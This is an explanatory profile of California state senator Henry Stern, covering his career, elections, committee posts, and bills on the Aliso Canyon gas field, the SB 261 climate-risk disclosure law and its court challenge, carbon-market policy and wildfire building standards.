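# Henry Stern: environmental lawyer and California state senator

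## Who is Henry Stern, and what posts has he held?

Henry Stern is an American environmental lawyer and a Democratic member of the California State Senate. He represents District 27, which covers parts of Los Angeles and Ventura counties. He won the seat in November 2016, at age 34, succeeding Fran Pavley, a Democrat whose climate and energy bills he had helped write. *Henry Stern*, a profile by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, describes him as the first millennial in the Senate and one of its most outspoken advocates for green energy. He was re-elected in 2020 and 2024, and between those elections he ran for the Los Angeles County Board of Supervisors and lost. His current term ends in December 2028, and he cannot run for another.

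### How the California Senate works

The Senate has 40 members, who represent one district each and serve four-year terms. Half the seats are up for election every two years, and District 27's is filled in presidential election years. Candidates of all parties appear on one ballot in the spring primary, and the top two advance to the November election. LAist (2024), a Los Angeles public news service, counted 32 Democrats and eight Republicans in the chamber that year. Raising taxes or putting a constitutional amendment on the ballot takes a two-thirds vote, which Democrats can reach without any Republicans. An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority of 21 votes, so a Democrat like Stern mostly has to win over other Democrats.

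Every bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and steers it through both houses. Other members can show support by signing on as coauthors, as Stern did in 2024 for SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of large AI models. The bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which hold hearings and can amend or stop it. If it would cost the state money, it must also pass the appropriations committee. Then the full house votes, and the bill starts over in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first has to vote on the changes. Stern's wildlife trade bill, SB 1175 (2020), died because it came back from the Assembly too late for a Senate vote, according to *Senator Henry Stern*, his official biography from the California Senate Democrats.

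A bill that both houses pass goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it, or do nothing and let it become law. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades.

Bill numbers restart with each two-year session, so the year is needed to tell bills apart. Stern has had two bills numbered SB 596. The 2017 bill would have created a commission to run civics conferences for high school students, but the governor vetoed it. The 2020 bill became law and has county agencies tell people who apply for certain benefits that they may also qualify for cheaper electricity on medical grounds.

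### Training and work before 2016

Stern graduated from Harvard in 2004 and from law school at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Henry Stern, Senator*. He became interested in the environment in law school. During his first campaign, he told UCLA's student newspaper that he came to it "more from the business perspective" and that surfing had made him want to protect the ocean (Daily Bruin, *Law lecturer runs for Senate to promote clean energy, low-cost college*, 2016). He advised Ben Allen, now a fellow state senator, on energy and environmental policy when Allen was the student member of the University of California's governing board. The two pushed for stricter green building standards on the university's campuses.

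His early jobs are harder to date. VerdeXchange's *Henry Stern*, a speaker biography from a green economy conference, says he taught civics, advocated for juvenile justice and founded a tech incubator, but gives no dates. A profile by the California Family Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group that mostly disapproves of his votes, says he taught high school civics and investigated juvenile justice cases for Legal Aid. The five years between his two degrees leave room for a couple of years of such work before law school, and he probably taught then.

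In 2009 Stern went to Washington to work for Henry Waxman, the Los Angeles congressman who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Biographies differ on his title. VerdeXchange calls him counsel to Waxman on the committee, and the Family Council calls him junior staff counsel. *Henry Stern*, an entry in JoinCalifornia's database of the state's election history, gives the most modest and most exact title, assistant to the senior counsel, which sounds about right for someone just out of law school. The committee was then writing the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have put a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The House passed it that June, but the Senate never voted on it.

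Stern then went into private practice. Starting in 2009, he spent about two years at a Washington law firm, where his work included climate change, according to the Jewish Journal's *Jewish Dems face off in costly state senate contest* (2016). CalMatters says the firm specializes in climate, energy and environmental law. Over the years, his clients included clean energy companies and, according to the Air Resources Board, community groups in places heavily exposed to environmental harm.

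Working for Senator Pavley from 2011 to 2016 made Stern's career. According to the California State Senate's *Archives*, she had taught middle school for 28 years and served as the first mayor of Agoura Hills, a small city west of Los Angeles, before she entered the legislature. By the time she hired Stern, she was the legislator most closely associated with California's climate laws, including AB 32 (2006), which required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. JoinCalifornia lists Stern's formal title as principal consultant to the Senate Select Committee on Climate Change and AB 32 Implementation. Campaign coverage and most biographies call him Pavley's senior policy adviser during the same period.

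According to the Jewish Journal, Stern wrote many of Pavley's bills in those years, including most of her environmental legislation. VerdeXchange lists climate change, fracking, the drought, teacher shortages and women's health among his subjects, and credits him with leading her work on SB 380 (2016), her response to the gas leak at Aliso Canyon. Staff in Sacramento draft much of what members introduce, so part of Stern's influence on state law is in bills that carry Pavley's name. Nobody outside the office can say exactly how much of any one bill was his.

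He was also teaching a seminar on climate law and policy at UCLA's law school with Cara Horowitz, who helped run the school's climate institute. Horowitz told the Daily Bruin that she handled the legal theory while Stern explained how laws and policy worked in Sacramento.

### Elections

Term limits barred Pavley from running again in 2016, and until January of that year Stern looked certain to succeed her. Then Janice Kamenir-Reznik, a 64-year-old land-use and environmental lawyer, entered the race. She had co-founded Jewish World Watch, which campaigns against genocide. Sheila Kuehl, a Los Angeles County supervisor, switched her endorsement from Stern to Kamenir-Reznik, an old friend. Kuehl's predecessor, Zev Yaroslavsky, also switched his endorsement to Kamenir-Reznik.

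Stern and Kamenir-Reznik, both Democrats, agreed on nearly everything, but they spent the spring accusing each other of taking money from fossil fuel interests. The Jewish Journal's account of the donations gives little support to either charge. Stern's campaign pointed to $17,300 that a Chevron-funded committee had given to a dentists' committee backing Kamenir-Reznik. The dentists' association answered that the contribution was polling data, not cash. Kuehl, in a recorded phone message for Kamenir-Reznik, tied Stern to the owner of the leaking gas field. The owner's parent company, Sempra Energy, had given him $1,500, and an employee of the utility had given $250, out of nearly $900,000 he had raised. His campaign later gave the same amount to the American Lung Association. He had also received $9,000 from employees of his old law firm, which represented Sempra. The larger sums came from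 outside groups with other interests. Committees for dentists and apartment owners spent close to $300,000 supporting Kamenir-Reznik, and dentists and a second real estate group spent another $180,000 opposing Stern.

Five Democrats split their party's vote in the June primary, and the only Republican, Steve Fazio, finished first with 37.1%. Stern came second with 27.3%, ahead of Kamenir-Reznik's 19.2%. The Democrats together took almost 63%, so Fazio's lead was a poor guide to the November result. Stern won the general election by 55.9% to 44.1%.

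His platform that year prioritized resisting oil and gas companies and creating incentives for clean transportation and renewable energy. It also promised money for schools and local public safety. He told the Daily Bruin that he wanted to turn Porter Ranch, the neighborhood next to the gas leak, into the greenest town in the country, and that with shared batteries "we could turn a house into a power plant and a gas station." He also wanted to make public universities cheaper and let students take part in legislative hearings from their phones.

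*Henry Stern*, an entry in the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, lists President Barack Obama among his endorsers, along with Pavley, Allen and the congressmen Ted Lieu and Brad Sherman. Governor Jerry Brown, the Sierra Club and the association of Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies also backed him. The legislature's Jewish caucus chose him over Kamenir-Reznik, whom US Senator Dianne Feinstein supported. Some of his support came from Hollywood. Stern and his father, the actor Daniel Stern, had helped pass a state tax credit for film production in 2014.

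| Contest | Stern | Leading opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Senate primary | 57,189 (27.3%) | Steve Fazio (R), 77,770 (37.1%) |
| 2016 Senate general | 218,655 (55.9%) | Steve Fazio (R), 172,827 (44.1%) |
| 2020 Senate primary | 158,184 (63.8%) | Houman Salem (R), 89,646 (36.2%) |
| 2020 Senate general | 284,797 (60.2%) | Houman Salem (R), 188,421 (39.8%) |
| 2022 county supervisor primary | 82,852 (24.3%) | Bob Hertzberg, 105,923 (31.1%); Lindsey Horvath, 94,528 (27.7%) |
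| 2024 Senate primary | 98,160 (44.1%) | Lucie Volotzky (R), 84,758 (38.1%) |
| 2024 Senate general | 270,005 (59.5%) | Lucie Volotzky (R), 183,967 (40.5%) |

Stern won both reelections comfortably. In 2020, he took 64.6% of the vote in Los Angeles County but only 53.2% in Ventura County, which cast nearly two-fifths of the district's vote, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California State Senate* (2020). His share of the 2024 primary vote was low because a second Democrat, Susan Collins, drew 17.8%.

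The loss came in 2022, when Kuehl retired from the Board of Supervisors and Stern ran for her seat. The board's five members govern the most populous county in the United States, so a state senator gives up little by moving there. Stern finished third, 11,676 votes short of the runoff. The Santa Monica Daily Press (2022) put his share of the certified count at 24.31%. JoinCalifornia gives 22%, which probably dates from election night, when FOX 11's *Hertzberg, Horvath lead field for open LA County supervisor seat; Solis reelected* reported 22.6% in early returns. Stern waited two weeks as late ballots came in, then conceded on June 22 in a video filmed outside the State Capitol. An earlier article in the Santa Monica Daily Press (2022) noted that he endorsed neither remaining candidate. Horvath won in November. Stern stayed in the Senate, where he had two years left in his term.

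### The district

In 2016, District 27 ran from the suburbs along the Ventura Freeway over the Santa Monica Mountains to the coast at Malibu, where Stern was born. It also included Porter Ranch, at the northern edge of the San Fernando Valley, and Thousand Oaks in Ventura County.

An independent commission redraws California's Senate districts after every census. Stern's seat was not up for election in 2022, so he did not run in the district drawn after the 2020 census until 2024, and the old boundaries stayed in force until December 1 of that year, according to Ballotpedia's *California State Senate District 27*. The Family Council lists the present district as covering Thousand Oaks and Simi Valley in Ventura County, part of Santa Clarita, and several San Fernando Valley neighborhoods, including Chatsworth, Encino and North Hollywood. This list is a rough guide at best, but it includes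 no coastal town.

Malibu appears to have moved from Stern's district to Ben Allen's. According to JoinCalifornia, the Palisades Fire of January 2025, which burned along the coast, was in Allen's district and entered Stern's only after it crossed Mulholland Drive, on the crest of the mountains. The Air Resources Board's biography of Stern still lists sea level rise among the climate damage in his district, which was true under the old district map.

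### Committee chairs and the Air Resources Board

Much of a California legislator's power comes from committees, especially from chairing one. The chair of a policy committee sets the agenda, directs the staff who analyze each bill, and negotiates changes with the author before a vote. A chair who dislikes a bill can often deny it a hearing. Chairs can also call oversight hearings and question agency heads or utility executives in public. Joint committees, which have members from both houses, mostly do oversight. They investigate and advise, and seldom handle bills.

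Stern first became a committee chair in 2017, as a new senator, leading the Elections and Constitutional Amendments Committee. Several of his early bills dealt with elections. SB 286 (2017) let people who had asked for a mail ballot cast a regular ballot in person, and SB 332 (2017) made it easier for foster youth to register to vote. Both became law. He kept working on election law after he left the chair. SB 636 (2019), which would have listed each statewide measure's supporters and opponents on the ballot, died in the Assembly, but SB 739 (2020), which set penalties for misleading people about voting by mail, became law.

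In 2018 he became chair of the Natural Resources and Water Committee, which better matched his training, and he held the post through the 2021–2022 session. The Senate Democrats' biography still lists him as chair, but most of that text dates from about 2020. Ballotpedia lists him as an ordinary member of the committee since 2023.

Sources agree that Stern chairs an emergency management committee but differ on which one. He became chair of the Joint Legislative Committee on Emergency Management around 2020 and still held the post in 2021–2022. Ballotpedia omits it from his 2023–2024 assignments, then lists him as chair of an "Emergency Management Committee" in 2025–2026. GovBuddy's *Henry Stern*, an entry in a commercial directory of legislators, listed him as chair of Senate Emergency Management on November 24, 2026. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, calls it the joint committee. The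 difference matters because the chair of a Senate committee can decide the fate of bills, while the chair of the joint committee mainly runs hearings.

Stern was vice chair of the Joint Legislative Committee on Climate Change Policies in 2019–2020 and chair in 2023–2024, and then became vice chair again. The San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Valley 200* (2024), a list of influential local people, describes the chair's work as overseeing the state's progress toward carbon neutrality. Throughout this period he has also been an ordinary member of the Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee, which handles bills on electricity and gas companies, and the Judiciary Committee, which handles privacy and legal liability.

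Since January 12, 2023, Stern has also been a nonvoting member of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state agency that regulates air pollution and greenhouse gases. Toni Atkins, then the leader of the Senate, appointed him to one of two such seats that the legislature gained through AB 197 (2016), the same law that created the joint climate committee. Stern can question the staff and argue with the other members. CARB turns broad climate laws into detailed rules for refineries, carmakers and other businesses, so a seat there gives a legislator an early view of how the state will apply the laws he voted for.

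Term limits will end Stern's time in the legislature on December 4, 2028. Under a ballot measure that California voters approved in 2012, anyone who entered the legislature after that can serve 12 years in total, in either house or both. Stern never sat in the Assembly, so he can serve all 12 in the Senate. Voters in District 27 will choose his successor in November 2028.

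## What has he done on gas, clean energy and climate disclosure?

### Aliso Canyon

Stern first worked on Aliso Canyon as Pavley's aide, and he returned to it repeatedly as a senator. Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) stores natural gas there in an emptied oil reservoir. It pumps gas in when demand is low and draws it out when customers burn more than the pipelines can deliver. In October 2015 a well there, SS-25, failed. It released 107,000 tons of gas over four months, according to RTO Insider's *California PUC Proposes Aliso Canyon Endgame* (2022). Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Nieves (2024), in *California officials approve plan to eventually close Aliso Canyon gas facility*, calls the release the nation's largest methane leak.

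SB 380 (2016), the bill Stern worked on for Pavley, led the regulator of the state's private utilities, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to investigate whether the Los Angeles region could use the field less or not at all. The investigation began in February 2017. It had two conditions, according to the CPUC's *2025 Aliso Canyon Biennial Assessment* (2025): gas and electricity had to stay reliable, and rates had to stay "just and reasonable." Those conditions are the main reason the field is still open.

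In his first year as a senator, Stern sought to reduce demand for gas. SB 801 (2017) required two electric utilities, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power and Southern California Edison, to install cost-effective energy storage on the grid, according to the California Senate Democrats. Batteries that supply power in the evening reduce the use of gas plants, which then need less gas from storage. SB 463 (2019), a safety bill, required the state's oil and gas regulator to monitor chemicals released from gas storage wells and supervise storage operators more closely, after evidence of improper activities at Aliso Canyon. Both bills became law.

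Meanwhile the CPUC was letting SoCalGas store more gas. It had cut the field's limit after the leak, then raised it to 41 billion cubic feet in 2021. In 2023 it raised the limit again, to 68.6 billion, the most that another state agency considers safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘My mind is just blown.’ California allows more gas storage* (2023). The commission's president said the increase did not mean using more gas.

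Between those two increases, Stern tried to push the commission toward closure with SB 1486 (2022). The bill would have required the commission to consider shrinking or closing the field as part of its existing investigation, and called for a yearly report on reducing gas demand through clean hydrogen projects. The proposal was mild, since the commission was already studying closure. It failed on the Senate floor, according to CARB, even though Stern's own party dominated the chamber.

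In December 2024 the CPUC voted 4–0 to tie closure of the Aliso Canyon gas storage field to demand. The target is for Southern California to need no more than 4,121 million cubic feet of gas on a peak winter day, the amount the system can deliver without the field. Staff check progress every two years. Once the forecast for two years ahead falls to the target, and an assessment shows that closure would not endanger reliability or rates, the commission will open a new proceeding on closing the field (CPUC, 2024). It could still decide to keep the field open.

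A CPUC staff presentation puts peak demand at 4,618 million cubic feet for the winter of 2024–25 and 4,295 million for 2029–30, which is still 174 million above the target. At that pace, demand would reach the target around the winter of 2032–33. The review could open a year or two earlier because it depends on forecast demand.

Legal Planet's *CPUC Should Set a Date for Closing Aliso Canyon* (2024) objected that the draft decision included language about moving away from gas but no deadline for closing the field. A deadline would give utilities and builders a date to plan around. Without one, people in Porter Ranch have to live beside the field until millions of other customers burn less gas.

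The case for keeping the Aliso Canyon storage field rests mainly on gas demand on the coldest days. Sawin (2026), in testimony for SoCalGas titled *Reliability Impacts*, estimates that the region would need about 550 million cubic feet from the field on the kind of winter day that comes once in ten years, or about an eighth of forecast demand. A shortfall that large could disrupt home heating and gas-fired power plants at the same time. Storage also protects customers from sudden price increases, though CPUC staff found the economic effects harder to predict than the physical ones. These are good reasons to keep the field for the next few winters, but weaker reasons for refusing to set a year for closing it.

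Aliso Canyon was still open in 2026, and the debate was now about how much gas it should hold. CPUC staff recommended lowering the limit by 10 billion cubic feet, to 58.6 billion, but said a smaller cut might be wiser. The Sierra Club (2026) protested the application SoCalGas filed in response to the 2024 decision, and says the company's forecast of peak demand contains errors. If the forecast is too high, the field will stay open longer than it needs to. In their *Joint Petition for Modification*, SoCalGas and Indicated Shippers, a group of large gas users, asked the commission to change its plans for the next assessment.

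### Heating, microgrids and other energy bills

Much of the gas that Southern California burns on a cold day goes to furnaces and water heaters. SB 1477 (2018) created statewide incentives for lower-emission equipment for heating rooms and water, which in practice mostly means electric heat pumps. It set aside $50 million a year for four years from the sale of pollution allowances that the state gives to gas companies.

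Two programs followed. BUILD, which the California Energy Commission runs, received $80 million to help developers build new low-income housing without gas. TECH Clean California received $120 million, largely to put heat pumps in existing homes and train the contractors who install them. Together they come to about $14 for each home in the state, which could help start a market but not pay to convert California's buildings.

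SB 1339 (2018) dealt with microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one and run on their own. A hospital or a neighborhood might build one from solar panels and batteries to get through a blackout. Ordinary electricity rates don't suit microgrid owners, who may buy little power most of the year but still want the utility's lines as a backup. The law required the CPUC to make connecting easier and to write separate rates where needed for customers of the large private utilities. It also barred the commission from shifting costs onto other customers, and most of the argument since has been over how to prevent this. Few people will build microgrids if they have to pay the full cost of backup service, but other customers have to cover any discount.

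The commission adopted rates and rules in January 2021, a little after the law's deadline, along with a $200 million incentive program for microgrids in vulnerable communities. Stern had already tried to go further with SB 1215 (2020), which would have required the commission to identify the critical facilities most in need of reliable power, but the bill died in the Assembly.

SB 423 (2021), which also became law, required the Energy Commission to assess "firm" zero-carbon resources, meaning clean sources such as geothermal plants that can supply power at any hour. Stern's more ambitious bills failed. Existing law required the state to cut its emissions to 40% below the 1990 level by 2030. SB 582 (2021) would have required a cut of at least 40% and as much as 80%, but it never got a vote on the Senate floor. SB 633 (2020) and SB 551 (2021) would each have created a state authority for electric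 vehicles, but both died in the Assembly.

### SB 261 and climate-related financial risk

SB 261 (2023) could affect more companies than any of these other bills, but California has never been able to enforce it fully. The law applies to US companies, except insurers, that do business in California and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, wherever they are headquartered. Every two years, a covered company has to publish a report on its website describing the climate-related financial risks it faces and what it is doing to reduce or adapt to them. The first reports were due on January 1, 2026.

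The law defines these risks as material harm to a company's finances from the physical effects of climate change or the shift away from fossil fuels. A food company might report that drought threatens its suppliers, and a refiner might report that its customers are switching to electric cars. Companies must follow the framework of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group of financial experts, or an equivalent standard. A company that cannot complete part of the report must explain the gap and how it plans to fill it. CARB can fine a company up to $50,000 per reporting year, which is at most 0.01% of a covered company's revenue, so the law depends mostly on investors reading the reports.

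Stern wrote SB 261 (2023), which makes companies disclose their climate risks, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 253 (2023), which makes them disclose their emissions. Profiles of Stern sometimes credit him with both laws, as the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Valley 200 2025* (2025) does. *California Legislature Closes Session With New Measures to Advance Climate Leadership*, an advocates' summary of the 2023 bills, lists only SB 261 under his name. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills that year.

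| | SB 261 | SB 253 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Henry Stern | Scott Wiener |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million | Over $1 billion |
| Subject of the report | Financial risks from climate change, and the company's response | Greenhouse gas emissions |
| Frequency | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per reporting year | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Enforcement in late 2026 | Blocked | Scope 1 and 2 in force, Scope 3 blocked |

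SB 253 divides emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain from the company's suppliers to its customers, such as the exhaust from cars burning an oil company's gasoline.

### The court case

The US Chamber of Commerce, the California Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and other business groups sued in January 2024, according to Debevoise's *California SB 261* (2025). They mainly argued that both laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on controversial policy questions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). They also argued that the laws conflict with the federal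 Clean Air Act and burden trade between states. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reports that, outside court, opponents complained of the cost.

California replied that investors lack reliable information about emissions and climate risk, and that disclosure pushes companies to pollute less. It also said that some companies mislead consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible.

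A federal district court refused to block either law in August 2025, and the business groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On November 18, 2025, six weeks before the first SB 261 reports were due, the appeals court suspended enforcement of SB 261, but not SB 253, during the appeal. The order came during a CARB workshop on carrying out the two laws, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* notes that the order formally protected only the plaintiffs' members, but those members include many of the country's largest companies. CARB kept working on rules for both laws, and the Sabin Center (2026), a climate law institute at Columbia University, commented on its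 draft that February.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal on November 9, 2026, and the outcome depended on what kind of speech each law requires. When a state makes a company disclose facts closely tied to a sale or an investment, courts usually treat the disclosure as commercial speech. The state then needs a substantial reason and a rule that directly serves it. For most other compelled speech, the state needs a compelling reason and must show that no less restrictive rule would work, a test that few laws pass.

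A divided panel found that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech and that California can probably require them. The judges accepted the state's arguments about investors and emissions, and credited studies that found mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. They rejected the state's argument about misleading advertising because it lacked evidence. The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns other businesses' conduct and companies would often have to rely on rough estimates.

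SB 261 probably fails in its entirety. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the majority objected that companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and then judge how climate change should shape their business. The judges called some of the required content "subjective ideological assessments," as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). They reasoned that California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly, and that it had not shown that SB 261 would reduce emissions.

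Fact and opinion are harder to separate than the court suggested. Federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which also takes prediction and judgment. The business groups' better argument is that SB 261 makes companies discuss a politically contested subject using a framework the state has chosen.

The ruling is preliminary and concerns which side is likely to win. The case now returns to the district court, which must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain valid without Scope 3. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, the day after the ruling. Either side had until about November 23 to ask for a rehearing by a larger panel, and the Supreme Court could still take the case. Stern's law remains on the books, but California cannot enforce it against members of the business groups that sued. The legislature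 could try a narrower version in 2027, while Stern is still in the Senate.

### The Cap-and-Invest letter

In 2026 Stern also challenged CARB, where he is a nonvoting member. Its Cap-and-Invest program requires refineries, power plants and other large polluters to hold an allowance for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. The state reduces the supply of allowances over time and auctions many of them to fund climate programs. If CARB issues extra allowances or gives more away, companies save money, but the price of pollution and the state's revenue fall.

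That spring, CARB proposed changes to California's cap-and-invest program that would have helped the oil industry. On April 27, Stern and other legislators wrote to CARB's chair, Lauren Sanchez, asking her to reject them. *Dozens of California Dems oppose weakened cap-and-invest plan* (Nieves, 2026) reports that 28 Democrats from both houses signed the letter. The signers warned that the changes could weaken the state's emissions targets and put new allowances on the market (VX News, *California Lawmakers Urge CARB to Reconsider Cap-and-Invest Amendments*, 2026). Stern's office added that billions of dollars for utility bill relief and wildfire prevention were at risk while oil companies made "wartime profits" (Senator Henry Stern, *28 California Legislators Urge CARB to Hold Oil Industry Accountable*).

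Earlier in April, a bipartisan group of 22 other legislators had asked CARB for more flexibility for refineries and other businesses (von Kaenel, 2026, *California lawmakers call for more flexibility in carbon market rewrite*). They feared that a tighter cap would raise prices and drive companies out of the state. By May, moderate and progressive Democrats were openly split (Nieves, 2026, *California Democrats divided on proposed cap-and-invest changes*).

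Both sides had a point about money, since refiners can pass the cost of allowances on to drivers, but the auctions also fund programs that lower other household bills. Newsom endorsed the new rules, and in June Senate Democrats threatened to block his priorities in response, according to *California Democrats threaten to block Newsom priorities over imperiled climate deal* (Lazo and Yu, 2026). Stern's side seems to have lost most of this fight. Sierra Club California's *2026 Legislative Scorecard* (Sharma, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says that CARB's "industry-backed rollbacks" left many environmental programs short of money that year.

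### The UN climate conferences

Stern attended COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. The Climate Center, a California advocacy group, lists him in *We’re at the UN climate conference in Brazil* among the officials who took part in its events. Its page *Advancing Affordability Through Electrification* has a photograph of him at the conference with Senator Josh Becker. The two held a press conference on rising electricity costs and SB 254 (2025), a new state law meant to limit those costs.

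Stern had also planned to talk about corporate climate disclosure at the conference, according to his *As UN Climate Summit (COP30) Launches in Brazil Over Trump Threats*. The Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the conference. He was also interested in Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emissions reductions. His office said ordinary carbon offsets, which pay for reductions elsewhere, had proved unreliable at protecting rainforests, and he wanted to follow Brazil's plan for a new forest fund.

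He probably also attended COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, but this is harder to confirm. Senator Josh Becker's *California Senate Committee Chairs at COP31 Warn Against New Amazon Oil Investment* (2026) presents a joint statement by Becker, Stern and Ben Allen as coming from the conference. The Governor of California's *As Trump leaves America’s seat empty, Governor Newsom leads California delegation* (2026) names none of the three, but apart from Newsom's wife it lists only state executive-branch officials.

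The three senators asked Ecuador to cancel an auction of Amazon oil rights planned for December, and urged companies and investors to stay out of it. They cited a 2021 estimate by two environmental groups that California received about half of the crude oil exported from the onshore Amazon. That gives the state some influence as a customer, though it has no authority over the auction. The conference ended on November 22 without an overarching political agreement.

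Stern's SB 1300 (2026) would add international climate agreements to the topics CARB covers in its annual presentation to the joint climate committee. The bill passed its first committee 7–0 in April, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1300* (2026).

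## What has he done on wildfire, emergencies and mental illness?

### The Woolsey fire

The Woolsey fire started on November 8, 2018, in the hills south of Simi Valley and crossed the Ventura Freeway on its way to the ocean at Malibu. It killed three people, destroyed more than 1,600 buildings and burned nearly 100,000 acres, much of it in Stern's district. Stern evacuated and reportedly lost his home. In SCVNews' *State Senators Announce $1 Billion Wildfire Prevention Package Legislation*, he said only that the fire had affected him personally.

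Within two weeks Stern was raising money for recovery. CalMatters lists four donations, totaling $68,500, made for that purpose at his request on November 19 and 20. One donor gave $50,000 of the total. California legislators have to report large gifts they solicit for other people's causes.

Near the fire's second anniversary, he spoke on the podcast Then There's California (2020) about the emotional and psychological effects of evacuating and surviving. He had already written SB 542 (2019), a law that presumes a firefighter's or police officer's post-traumatic stress injury comes from the job, which makes it easier to get workers' compensation. Employers can still dispute a claim, but they have to produce the evidence.

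### Paying for prevention

SB 45 (2020) would have asked voters to let the state borrow $5.5 billion for fire prevention and climate protection. The California Senate Democrats list it among Stern's bills, but Ben Allen was the lead author and Stern was a coauthor. It passed the Senate in January 2020. The pandemic then turned a state budget surplus into a projected deficit of about $54 billion, the state's leaders gave up on a climate bond for that year, and the bill died in the Assembly.

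There was also a reasonable objection to borrowing to clear land, since brush grows back within a few years while the state repays a bond over decades. Borrowing is better suited to reservoirs and fire stations. Voters accepted the idea anyway in 2024, when they passed Proposition 4, a $10 billion climate bond that Allen also led.

When its budget recovered in 2021, the state could pay for wildfire preparation without a bond. Newsom approved $536 million that April. Stern and six other senators then proposed another $1 billion, along with 11 bills. Stern was pleased that the Senate wanted to spend as much on protecting buildings as on thinning forests. Forest work does little for a district like his, where chaparral, a dense shrubland, covers most of the hills. He said local grants were already paying for buffers of oak trees there to slow the spread of embers.

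### Where to build

Stern's SB 474 (2020) would have barred certain kinds of construction in very high fire hazard severity zones, the most dangerous areas on the state's fire maps. It died in the Assembly. He tried again with SB 55 (2021), which would have limited building in fire zones and allowed taller, denser housing in safer places, but that bill also died.

The safety case is that every new hillside subdivision makes fires more likely and more damaging. People and their equipment start most fires. New residents have to leave by the same few canyon roads, and crews defending houses can't work on containing the fire. In 2021 Stern warned against building "deeper and deeper into very high-fire severity zones" without safety standards, according to SCVNews. He was arguing for SB 12, a milder bill with Senator Mike McGuire that also never became law. It would have set such standards instead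 of a ban.

The housing argument against a ban is that California is short of homes, and a ban would take land off the market without making it easier to build in the flat parts of cities, where zoning often keeps apartments out. Some buyers would move farther inland, to places that are also hot and dry. Wealthy towns in fire zones, such as Malibu, which lies entirely within one, could also use a ban as a reason to refuse affordable housing. Newsom made a version of this argument in September 2020 when he vetoed SB 182, a bill by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson on development in fire zones. He said it would give regions a way around their housing targets.

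Stern had the better argument about new subdivisions on open hillsides, where the added danger is large and the homes are rarely cheap. His case is weaker for empty lots in existing neighborhoods. A new house built to modern standards may be safer there than the older ones around it, and a ban on building doesn't protect the people already living next door. SB 55 partly addressed the housing objection by offering more density elsewhere, but it combined a demand that cities accept apartments with a demand that landowners accept a ban.

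### How to build

Stern had more success with building standards. SB 1348 (2020) would have required Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, to identify moderate and high hazard zones as well as very high ones, and would have extended the state's toughest ignition-resistant building standards to those zones. It would also have offered grants for clearing vegetation around homes and money for trained volunteers to inspect them.

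*As Wildfires Rage Throughout California, Stern Measures Focusing on Prevention, Preparation*, from Senator Henry Stern's office, reports that the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee 13–4. Nearly 400,000 acres had burned in the previous four days. But the bill died in the Assembly before the session ended less than two weeks later. The pandemic had shortened that year's calendar, and a bill that raised building costs was easy to put off.

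He brought most of it back as SB 63, probably his most important wildfire law, which Newsom signed in September 2021. Until then, the state's maps for cities showed only the very high zones, so they didn't distinguish a street just outside a zone from one in the middle of downtown. SB 63 added the two lower levels and extended the building standards to more land. The state fire marshal published the new city maps in February and March 2025, weeks after the Palisades and Eaton fires. However, the standards apply to new construction, and most of the houses at risk are old.

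Stern's SB 616 (2025) aimed to protect whole neighborhoods from wildfire by creating a Community Hardening Commission and a wildfire mitigation program. Hardening a house means replacing the parts that catch fire or let embers in, such as roofs and vents. The work protects less if the neighbors don't do it, because one burning house can set fire to the next. Stern had argued since 2021 that the work "has to be a community at a time." Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *Henry I. Stern*. Stern introduced two other wildfire bills the next year, and both became law.

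### Blackouts and evacuation

Stern chairs a committee on emergencies, and much of his work on the subject concerns people who can't easily evacuate or who depend on electricity. In a public safety power shutoff, a utility cuts power so that its lines can't start a fire in high winds. The shutoff may well prevent a disaster, but it also stops breathing machines and electric wheelchair chargers, and it can cut off phone service when people need a warning.

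AB 2213 (2020) lets county social services agencies give emergency services the phone numbers and email addresses of elderly and disabled residents. Counties have these details because they run benefit programs, while a fire department may not know who needs help getting out. Monique Limón, then in the Assembly, was the bill's author, and Stern added the contents of his own SB 753 to it. Disability Rights California and groups for the elderly supported the bill, although sharing a list of disabled people raises a privacy concern. It passed its last Senate committee 7–0 and became law.

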